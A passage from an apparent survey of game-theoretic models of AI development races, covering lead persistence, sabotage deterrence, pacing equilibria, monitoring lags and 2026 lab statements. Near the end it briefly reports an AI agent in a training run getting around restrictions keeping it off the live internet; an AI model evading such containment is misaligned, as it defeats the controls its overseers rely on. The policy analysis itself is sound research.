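| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital interact, and no simple condition exists |

If a = b = −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. But if β = ρ = 0.3 and hardware is plentiful, βρ (0.09) exceeds ab (0.04), so the lead eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.15, the lead shrinks. A lead can therefore last even if AI does not speed up its own improvement.

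Scarce hardware can hold the leader back or entrench its lead. With a = c = −0.2 and β = 0.3, the lead shrinks if μ = 0.05, because βμ (0.015) is less than a(c + μ) (0.03). If μ = 0.1, βμ (0.03) is greater than a(c + μ) (0.02), and the lead grows because the leader's extra income buys hardware faster than its advantage wears off.

Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations with fast or slow capital and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, drawing the other values at random from wide ranges. Depending on the scenario, the lead was self-reinforcing in 76 to 80 per cent of runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent. The lead in the remaining self-reinforcing runs was probably too small to count as dominance, since the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

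These shares depend heavily on how the random inputs were drawn. Sytsma drew a from between −0.3 and 0.5, so a technological lead is self-reinforcing in about 62 per cent of runs. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 such gaps. Someone who gives self-reinforcing progress a one-in-five chance would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time, rather than half the time as in the full set of runs. The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on rough assumptions, including that a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research stays with the leader.

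Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and had the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, called "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and hardware expansion. The other, called "ecosystem containment", limits the spread of the leader's AI, for instance by keeping it out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented at its strongest setting.

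| | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

These policies work better when they start earlier, and with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early enough. But the model assumes that the follower pays nothing for these policies and that the leader doesn't respond to them. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict that rival's access to hardware unless it controlled an essential supply.

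The model also leaves out loss of control, misuse and alignment failures, and assumes that AGI works reliably. A leader in the model can therefore race towards a lasting advantage without any risk of catastrophe. Such an advantage, if available, makes racing more tempting in models that include that risk, and gives a laggard a reason to act before the gap widens.

### States and laboratories as different players

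Stafford and Trager count research by private firms as their government's own. States and laboratories differ enough for this to matter. Let V be the value of a developer's future income, H the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and s the share of this harm that the developer counts as its own. If another year of work raises its income by a proportion g and brings a chance λ of catastrophe, it continues if

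gV > λ(V + sH).

If g = 12 per cent, λ = 8 per cent and H = 10V, a laboratory that counts only its own losses continues, because 12 per cent exceeds 8 per cent. A government that counts a fifth of the harm to others, because those people are its citizens, compares 12 per cent with 24 per cent and stops. But if the government also cares about security and values another year of progress at 30 per cent, because it would otherwise fall behind a hostile rival, it continues too. States may therefore have more reason to race than laboratories do, even though they have more reason to fear a catastrophe.

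Developers' time horizons differ less predictably. A state usually outlives a company, so a trigger strategy is more likely to work with a state. A laboratory that may run out of money next year has little reason to protect an agreement whose benefits arrive over ten years. But an official facing an election may be just as impatient.

Laboratories and governments differ most clearly in how they can punish a rival that defects. A laboratory can do little except speed up, which adds to the danger. A government can fine or close laboratories on its own territory, and can use export controls, sanctions or force against other states. It could therefore settle a race among its own laboratories by law, but no higher authority can do the same for a race among governments.

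The race among companies and the race between states also affect each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one race among about five companies and another between the United States and China. He reports that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and that a political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder argued that AI rules would help China take the lead. In the models' terms, a government that fears a foreign rival expects to lose more by slowing its own laboratories. Ferguson proposes arms control between the two states to reduce the pressure on the companies.

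### Sabotage as a punishment

States can punish rivals by force, which laboratories cannot do. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from using AI to seize control by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

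In a repeated game, sabotage lowers P, the payoff under punishment. In the first prisoner's dilemma, a defector could always get at least 1 per period by racing. If sabotage reduces this to −1, the minimum discount factor that sustains an agreement falls from 0.5 to about 0.33.

The threat must also be credible, which depends on the gap between the countries. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, mutual pacing was worth 70 to each country, racing alone 77 and mutual racing 65. Suppose a successful attack leaves the racing country with 55 and restores an even, paced contest worth 70 to the attacker. Racing alone is then worth less on average than mutual pacing if attacks succeed at least 32 per cent of the time.

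Now suppose attacks succeed half the time, reduce the attacker's payoff by 1, and carry some risk of a war that leaves it with 0. An equal rival can get 65 by joining the race and, ignoring the risk of war, 66.5 by attacking, so it attacks only if that risk is below about 2 per cent. A laggard that cannot catch up gets 35 if it does nothing and, again ignoring the risk of war, 51.5 if it attacks, so it will accept a risk of up to 32 per cent. Sabotage is therefore a credible threat mainly from a rival that is losing badly.

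Critics doubt that this would produce stable deterrence. AI progress is gradual and partly secret, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, so states may disagree about when a rival has crossed the line. A country could disperse or bury its data centres and keep copies of its models, so an attack would only delay it. The threat of attack might also encourage the country to hide its work or finish before anyone could strike. If rivals can't tell whether a country is pacing or racing, they may attack one that is keeping to the agreement, and it then gains nothing by holding back. Root's single-round model, in which players sabotage each other, is closer to this outcome than to deterrence.

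### Which player sets the pace

Developers also differ in how much danger they accept. Suppose another year of work raises each developer's income by 12 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. Developer A takes full account of the risk and would stop if B stopped. Developer B acts as if the risk were 10.5 per cent, so it continues whatever A does. If stopping alone would not remove the danger, A continues too, so the less cautious developer determines what both do.

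This changes if B is well behind and only the most advanced systems are dangerous. A can then pause safely until B reaches the frontier, so A's caution determines the pace of the race while it leads. If B relies on copying A, the pause may last longer, because B has less to copy. But if B can gamble with a less advanced system, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, A may deploy early to forestall it, which is another case of the saviour premium.

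Risk tolerance also weakens the incentive to trade knowledge for restraint. In the example from *The IAEA Solution*, a distant laggard that ignores failures gains about 7.5 instead of 10 from the pact. A distant leader that ignores them loses 3.7 instead of 6.4 by breaking it.

A developer may race because it tolerates more risk or because it believes there is less. Evidence of danger may slow a developer that has underestimated the risk, but one that knows the risk and accepts it will slow down only if its payoffs change, through a bigger reward for restraint or a heavier penalty for racing.

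### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

In June 2026, Ferguson cited an estimate by Anthropic that foreign programmes, open-source models and other actors would match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months. Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, and Ferguson concluded that the United States would have such a system at least six months before China. The estimate is Anthropic's forecast about one of its own models, and it does not measure the gap between the two countries. Anthropic also takes a position in the debate, having called for policies to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

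A gap of this size suggests that the laggard is still in the race. The models do not specify how many months a discovery takes. If it takes six, a gap of 6 to 18 months equals one to three discoveries. That range covers every outcome in the example from *The IAEA Solution*: the laggard would refuse the pact at 6 months, both sides would keep it at 12, and the leader would refuse it at 18. A 24-month lead would be well outside the range in which the leader had any reason to share.

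China's position resembles Sytsma's cases in which hardware limits the use of AI. China cannot make the most advanced chips at scale, and Anthropic estimates that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute. But Ferguson notes that China is ahead in electricity generation and builds data centres faster, which would help it close the hardware gap if it obtained the chips.

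China is therefore far enough behind to worry but close enough to act, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts the greatest danger in this position if enmity is high. Ferguson thinks China's most obvious move would be against the supply of chips. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, as a step towards controlling the island and TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. This would be closer to sabotage than to a reckless deployment, and it would hit the leader's hardware, the part of its advantage that is hardest to replace quickly.

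## When rivals who can watch each other slow down

A firm may also slow down without a treaty, a payment or a threat of sabotage, because a catastrophe would end its profits. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two rival firms would do so. In their main model, no government intervenes and no contract binds the firms. Each firm always sees both firms' capabilities and can change its speed immediately.

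The profit function is again exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ). The hazard depends on D, which is how far the more advanced firm is above the safety threshold. At or below the threshold, the hazard is zero. Above it, the hazard can jump to a positive level and can keep rising with D, though not at an increasing rate. The discount rate r must exceed α − β, since otherwise two firms that raced forever without a catastrophe would have infinite payoffs.

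### Racing, pacing and the effective hazard

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. Two firms that are level with each other race if they are below the threshold, advance at the threshold's speed g if they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it. A firm that is ahead chooses its best response to a follower that is catching up, which often means slowing down until the follower draws level. The pacing strategy is more forgiving than a trigger strategy, because a pair that strays slightly above the threshold only has to wait for the threshold to catch up.

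Payoffs here are measured per unit of a firm's current profit. If two level firms on the threshold pace forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so pacing is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard that may keep rising. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount:

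R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard).

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.40. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 per unit of distance. A racing pair moves away from the threshold at 0.5 per unit of time, so the hazard passes 0.9 after 0.28 units of time and keeps rising. Discounting gives the later, higher hazards little weight, and the effective hazard is 0.9, which makes racing worth 1/2.9 = 0.345.

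Only the ratios between the rates matter, so a discount rate of 3 is less extreme than it looks. If it represents 10 per cent a year, one unit of time is 30 years. Full-speed progress then raises a firm's profit by about 6.7 per cent a year, a rival's progress lowers it by 3.3 per cent, and the effective hazard is 3 per cent a year.

### Three ranges of danger

The main theorem divides the effective hazard into three ranges.

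| Effective hazard | In the example | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is one; in none do firms that start level on the threshold pace forever |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is one; racing in every situation is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race together with two that pace together. When both speed up from g to 1, each gains (1 − g)α in profit growth from its own extra progress and loses (1 − g)β from its rival's. The net gain is 0.5 in the example, so racing together is worth more if the effective hazard is below 0.5. A firm can get at least this payoff without its rival's consent. If it starts racing from a tie, it sets the frontier, so the danger is the same whatever the rival does, and a slower rival only increases the firm's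 profit.

The upper cutoff concerns a leader on the threshold whose rival will race no matter what. By slowing down, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth, which is 1 in the example, and gets nothing in return because the rival keeps advancing. It therefore slows down alone only if the effective hazard is above 1.

None of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. In the lowest range, both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants an agreement. Wherever both prefer pacing together, pacing is also an equilibrium. This result depends on instant observation, which leaves a defector no time to gain by moving ahead before its rival can respond, as it could in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas.

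Fudenberg and Koh label the top range "pacing only", but their theorem is narrower than that. It tests two particular strategies and does not list every other equilibrium. Above the upper cutoff, racing fails because a firm with a strict lead on the threshold would rather slow down for a while. If two firms are exactly level, neither has that lead, and neither could reduce the danger by slowing down against a rival committed to racing.

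### Why the same danger supports two outcomes

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and the leader's payoff depends on what happens after that.

| Leader's choice | Rival paces once it is level | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
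| Slow down and let the rival catch up | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| Race forever | 0.345 | 0.345 |

If the leader slows down and the rival does too, the leader gives up a small lead for permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only a short safe interval, loses its lead, and must join the race anyway. So whether the leader slows down depends on whether it expects the rival to do the same, even though the hazard is the same in both cases.

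However, the leader risks only 1.5 per cent of its payoff by slowing down, and stands to gain 7 per cent. It should try if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will also slow down once it catches up. This kind of racing equilibrium lasts only because each firm is nearly certain that the other would keep racing if it slowed down, and a public trial slowdown might be enough to end it.

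A large lead changes this, because the follower takes longer to catch up and the leader gives up growth for that whole time before it can count on joint pacing. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, a leader with an advantage of more than 0.29 (almost nine years on the annual scale above) races forever, even though its rival would pace once it caught up. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down however large its lead is. At an effective hazard of 1.2, racing is worth only 0.3125 to the leader, whereas slowing down alone is worth up to 0.333.

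### Waiting for the threshold to catch up

A firm above the threshold has to stop until the threshold reaches it, which takes D/g.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms stop only if they are at most 0.06 above the threshold. On the annual scale, that gap is about two years of full-speed work, and getting back to the threshold by pausing takes almost four. If they are further above, they would lose too much growth and face too much risk during the pause, so they race forever. Firms that would have paced from the threshold may therefore be unable to return to it once they are well past it.

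The leader may also keep racing for a while before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a faster threshold, g = 0.9, and a hazard of 4.8 times the distance above it. A leader that starts 0.1 above the threshold and 0.15 ahead of its rival gets 0.3772 if it races forever, 0.3777 if it pauses at once, and 0.3783 if it races until it is about 0.15 above the threshold and then pauses. Its lead does not grow in the meantime, because the follower is racing too.

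Extra capability raises the leader's profit throughout the pause, but it also raises the hazard. While the rival is behind, only the leader has that capability, and benefits from it at a rate of α = 2. If the rival catches up before the pause ends, it has the extra capability too, and the leader's benefit falls to α − β = 1. The leader therefore keeps advancing until the rival would catch up at about the time the threshold arrives, and then stops.

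The leader gains less than 0.2 per cent from this detour, but the chance of a catastrophe before the threshold catches up rises from under 3 per cent to 30 per cent. The firm hardly cares which path it takes because it discounts the future heavily and counts only its own profits, though the choice would matter a great deal to anyone else exposed to the catastrophe. If the hazard is constant, the leader never makes such a detour and either stops at once or races forever.

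### Faster safety, greater danger and patience

Pacing is an equilibrium in more cases, and racing in fewer, when the safety threshold is at a higher speed, the hazard above that threshold is higher, or the discount rate is lower.

Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on the incentive to race. It makes racing less dangerous, because a racing pair moves away from the threshold more slowly. But it also makes pacing faster, so racing brings less extra growth. The second effect outweighs the first because the hazard never rises at an increasing rate. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium when the rate of safety progress, g, is below 0.1. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only one when g is higher.

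Racing can continue even when safety progress is very fast. If the hazard is proportional to the firms' distance from the safety threshold, and the threshold moves almost as fast as they do, two racing firms stay close to safety for a long time. In the example, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, as long as the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

Research that speeds up the threshold helps. But because a higher hazard favours pacing, research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold can hurt. If such research lowers the constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 while g stays at 0.5, two firms that were pacing at no risk start to race, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

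Patience matters only if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages. In the first example, where the hazard rises, cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Raising the discount rate to 7 lowers the effective hazard to 0.47, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

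### The threat of racing

The firms can also base their choices on the whole history of play. Fudenberg and Koh show that a trigger strategy sustains permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold if and only if joint pacing would give each firm at least as much as joint racing at every capability they will pass through. With the profit function above, this condition again gives the lower cutoff.

The trigger-strategy condition for repeated games required players to be patient enough to forgo D, the payoff from defecting before punishment starts. D does not appear here because a rival that sees a defection at once also starts racing at once, so the defector gets only the racing payoff. A delay before the rival can see new capabilities restores the incentive to defect.

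The proof also requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. Otherwise the threat to race is not credible, since a leader would rather slow down than carry it out. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets this condition, but one that rises without limit eventually violates it, although the forgiving pacing strategy can still work in that case. A technical weakness is that, in continuous time, a strategy that reacts to the slightest departure may be consistent with several paths, including some that drift away from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm values a set of strategies by the best path the set allows.

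This result applies to some unequal firms, because their profit functions can differ. If the hazard stays constant at 0.9 but the second firm gains more from its own progress, with α = 3 instead of 2, pacing is worth 0.50 to it and racing 0.53. The second firm therefore races, and the first can't prevent this by threatening to race too, so whether the pair can pace depends on the firm with more to gain from progress.

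Strategies that depend on past play can make matters worse as well as better. If a firm is patient enough that r plus the hazard is below α, there are equilibria in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both expect higher payoffs than they would from pacing. A big lead is very profitable under this profit function, so each firm accepts being behind for a while in exchange for being ahead later. But the first turn already takes the frontier above the threshold, so by cooperating in this way the firms accept a risk that pacing would have avoided.

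In every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold, the firms always race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the sum of r and that hazard is above (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 2 and β = 1, the sum must exceed 5. At r = 3, it is at most 3.5 when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, so the theorem does not rule out taking turns there.

The other result limits how dangerous an equilibrium can be, provided that r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. A firm that is level with its rival can pause and leave the rival in control of the frontier. The rival also wants to avoid a catastrophe, and by protecting its own profits it protects the firm that paused. Each firm can therefore secure a minimum payoff. Play that is too dangerous to deliver that minimum cannot be an equilibrium, which caps the probability of catastrophe by any given date.

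### What the assumptions leave out

The firms can start at different levels, but they have the same top speed and, in the main theorem, the same profit function. A follower therefore never overtakes a leader that keeps racing. It never gives up either, because development costs nothing. In the patent-race models, the cost of each step drove laggards out. Adding a cost of speed here would make pacing cheaper by comparison, but it might also drive followers out and leave the leader with no rival to wait for.

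In the model, the safety threshold rises at a rate that neither safety spending nor a pause can change. In practice, a pause may slow its rise if safety researchers need access to the newest systems. Two equally advanced firms that are 0.05 above the threshold, with the constant hazard of 0.9, get 0.354 by waiting and 0.345 by racing, so they wait. If the threshold rose at half speed during the pause, waiting would yield only 0.322 and they would race.

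In the model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so a follower can race up to the leader's level without adding any risk, however careless it is. This assumption suits dangers that depend on how powerful the best system is, but fits poorly with accidents that depend on each developer's own precautions.

The restriction on growth also limits which firms the model covers. If a year of racing by both firms doubled both their profits, α − β would be 0.69 a year, and the model would apply only to firms with a discount rate above 69 per cent. With a safety threshold that moved at half the top speed, such firms would pace only if the effective hazard were above 35 per cent a year. In the example on the annual scale, joint racing adds just 3.3 per cent a year to profits, which makes the profit lost through restraint look small. But the firms again count only their own profits, and any concern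 for others would favour pacing.

### What developers said and did in 2026

The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI. More than 1,200 had signed within a day of publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to provide tools that Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes as a verifiable brake, for use if necessary. The same article lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI's own statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

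Signing the letter did not slow anyone down, but the letter suggests that the signatories did not think they were in the situation this model describes, where every firm can already see what the others are doing. They were asking for the conditions under which pacing might work.

Two days after the letter appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. Under full observation that would be wrong, because firms that sincerely want everyone to pace are above the lower cutoff, where pacing is an equilibrium. Such firms may still race because they expect their rivals to race regardless or because they can't see a defection in time, but only the second case is a prisoner's dilemma.

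*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and that agreement might be difficult. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the next day, and Altman and Elon Musk backed it within hours (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Statements like these can matter in the middle range of the model, where each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the others. But they are easy to make, and a firm that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down.

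The source of the call is another reason for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The model partly supports this objection. If the earlier leader has an advantage of 0.1 and both firms slow to g immediately, the gap between them is preserved. The leader then gets 0.40, instead of the 0.37 it gets if the follower catches up first. The follower, measured against its own current profit, gets 0.40 instead of 0.47. So even firms that both want to pace can disagree about whether the follower should catch up first, and a leader may propose slowing down together partly to stay ahead.

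President Trump, however, said in late September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was far ahead of China and would stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If the model is applied to states, a leader with a large enough advantage does race forever. But Condon also reports that Trump considers fears of AI overblown, and a player who believes the hazard is low would race whether or not it had a lead. The same week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers.

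OpenAI's pause is better evidence than any of these statements, because the company stopped work. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Condon dates the wider pause to a few hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on 25 September.

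In some respects OpenAI acted like a firm that finds itself above the safety threshold. It stopped and made resumption depend on safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed a general rule that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, before continuing it. Such a rule would be a practical version of the threshold. However, the model doesn't include the way the pause began. OpenAI had discovered that its safeguards were weaker than it thought, which meant the threshold was lower than it had believed, whereas its capabilities had not suddenly risen.

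The pause does not show how OpenAI would behave if slowing down meant giving up a lot of profit. Even if a year of full-speed work doubled a developer's profit, a week of it would add only about 1.3 per cent, and a firm in any of the three ranges might give that up to repair a known fault. OpenAI may also have wanted to limit its legal and political exposure, since legislators were already pressing the laboratories to slow down. And if Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI would have raced to catch up under the pacing strategy. It paused instead, which suggests it saw a danger in its own work that did not depend on who was leading. The model leaves out that kind of danger.

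A laggard that keeps speeding ahead after the leader slows down may be following the pacing strategy exactly, because the strategy requires it to catch up first. Observers could easily misread this as a refusal to pace. A better test is whether the laggard slows down once the two are level. No leader held back until a rival drew level in the events of July to September 2026, so they don't show whether the rival would then have slowed down too.

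## What changes when developers cannot see each other's progress

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can coordinate their pace because each always sees the other's progress and can respond immediately. In practice, companies often keep their most advanced systems private, so a developer may not know how capable its rival is, whether the rival is still keeping to an agreement, or whether it would ever be willing to stop. Better information can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which of these things it reveals.

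### Knowing how capable a rival is

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented an early version of the 2016 model that the windfall-clause study later extended. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AGI first, and it avoids disaster with probability s. If it avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e measures their enmity towards the winner. In a disaster, every team gets 0. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

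The equilibrium level of safety depends on what the teams know. It can never exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead over the second team |

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster rises with each additional piece of knowledge, from zero in the first case to 33 per cent in the second and 42 per cent in the third.

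A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. If it starts at full safety and gives up one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel, so it has no reason to reduce safety. A team that knows it is weak does take risks, because it will probably lose otherwise. With a capability of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 25 per cent. The stronger team still wins, so this risk-taking does the most harm when both teams are weak.

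When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. In the earlier example with e = 0.5, a leader 0.2 ahead was 40 per cent safe. If it chose 50 per cent, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 30 per cent, and would have reason to, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival and losing only 0.25. If the leader stays at 40 per cent, the rival would have to drop to 20 per cent to draw level, which is worth no more to it than losing. Public knowledge is the most dangerous case here because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

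The order of the three cases by risk can change. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 78 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the chance of disaster is between 60 and 67 per cent in all three cases.

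### When openness helps

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m = 1 and 88 per cent when m = 10. Roussel and colleagues used the same curve, with 1/σ in place of m.

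In an example with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

Under public knowledge, the safety levels states choose depend heavily on decisiveness (m). Given the payoffs, two states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(0.9m), capped at 1. This is 22 per cent at m = 10 and 44 per cent at m = 5, and at m = 2 it reaches 100 per cent, so they take no risk. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability raises its safety level more slowly as m falls, and at lower m it can sometimes win by luck.

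The chance of disaster also depends on the gap between the states. At m = 10, it is 78 per cent if the states are level, 53 per cent if one leads by 0.5, and 9 per cent if one leads by 1. So openness helps if it shows that the rivals are far apart, or if luck still plays a large part in the outcome. It does harm if it shows two rivals that they are close together when a small lead would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to become more decisive as a technology matures. If they are right, publishing capabilities is safest early on.

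They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind, the country sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race. Their example of a weak state taking risks is the American missile build-up after Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet production. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

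The missile case does not fit the model well. The American air force overestimated Soviet strength, whereas the states in the model may be ignorant but never hold mistaken beliefs of this kind. The case is better evidence that a credible disclosure can calm a rival who overestimates the discloser's strength.

All these results also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count equally, each state benefits less from its own. With enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, states that were already taking some risk then choose only 55 per cent as much safety as before.

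The players cannot make agreements in either model. Each player chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information about its rival only to decide how hard to compete. When players meet repeatedly, they can also use information to reward restraint.

### Defection that goes unseen

The trigger-strategy condition assumed that a rival responds one period after a defection. Suppose instead that it takes k periods. The defector collects D in each of them and P in every later period, which is worth

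D(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

Pacing is worth C/(1 − δ), so the agreement holds if

δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With the earlier payoffs of D = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, δᵏ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the agreement holds for lags of up to six periods.

The prospect of AGI means that developers must respond to defections faster for an agreement to hold. A 50% chance of AGI arriving in any given year, combined with ordinary impatience, gave an effective discount factor of 0.45 a year. The agreement needed a factor of at least 0.5 over the response time, so it failed when developers took a year to respond. It would hold if each developer could detect and answer a defection within about ten months (0.45^0.87 ≈ 0.5).

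Detection can also be random. Suppose that random audits, like those in Young's model but able to identify a defector, catch one with probability q in each period. At δ = 0.9, q must be at least 11 per cent to deter defection. Audits at that rate take nine periods on average to catch a defector, although a fixed lag of seven periods was already too long. Discounting explains the difference, because early detection reduces a defector's gain by more than late detection increases it.

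### Capabilities that stay hidden until deployment

In a variant of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's new capabilities stay internal for a fixed time L before they become visible, earn profits and create danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but never catches up because both firms have the same top speed.

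Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 as before, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh measure payoffs from the moment when the first secret gains reach the market. For a further time L, the defector's deployed systems advance at full speed while its rival's still advance at speed g. After that, both race. Defecting is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

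The 2.4 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the growth from the firm's own progress, plus 0.5 for the rival's paced progress and 0.9 for the hazard. Once the rival races, the term for its progress rises from 0.5 to 1, which brings the total to 2.9. Permanent pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4.

| Lag L | Value of defecting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.50 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1.00 | 0.410 |

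The two are equal when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so pacing holds up to a lag of about 0.61.

That is 18 years on the annual scale used earlier, where one unit of time is 30 years. No laboratory could hide its work for so long, so secrecy hardly threatens these firms' agreement. It matters only when the hazard is close to 0.5, the lower of the two cutoffs for pacing, where the firms are almost indifferent between racing and pacing. The longest permissible lag falls to 15 months at a hazard of 0.55 and to three months at 0.51.

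If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival did not. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. But these are only Nash equilibria, so some may rest on threats that nobody would carry out.

The permissible lag is long because this model has no finishing line, so a secret lead raises profits but never decides the contest. In the trigger example, AGI could arrive before anyone noticed a defection, and the limit was ten months. Developers who expect AGI to decide the contest within a few years are closer to the trigger example.

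This variant's second assumption, that internal systems are harmless until the firm deploys them, may make secrecy look worse than it is. OpenAI's incident of 20 September happened in a training run. If a hidden system were as dangerous as a deployed one, and firms paced their internal capabilities accordingly, a defector would face the hazard of 0.9 at once but receive the extra profit only after the lag. With these numbers, defecting would never be worth more than 0.345, and the agreement would hold however long the lag.

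### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models when two firms stop advancing their technology. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. The hazard depends on the level of the most advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

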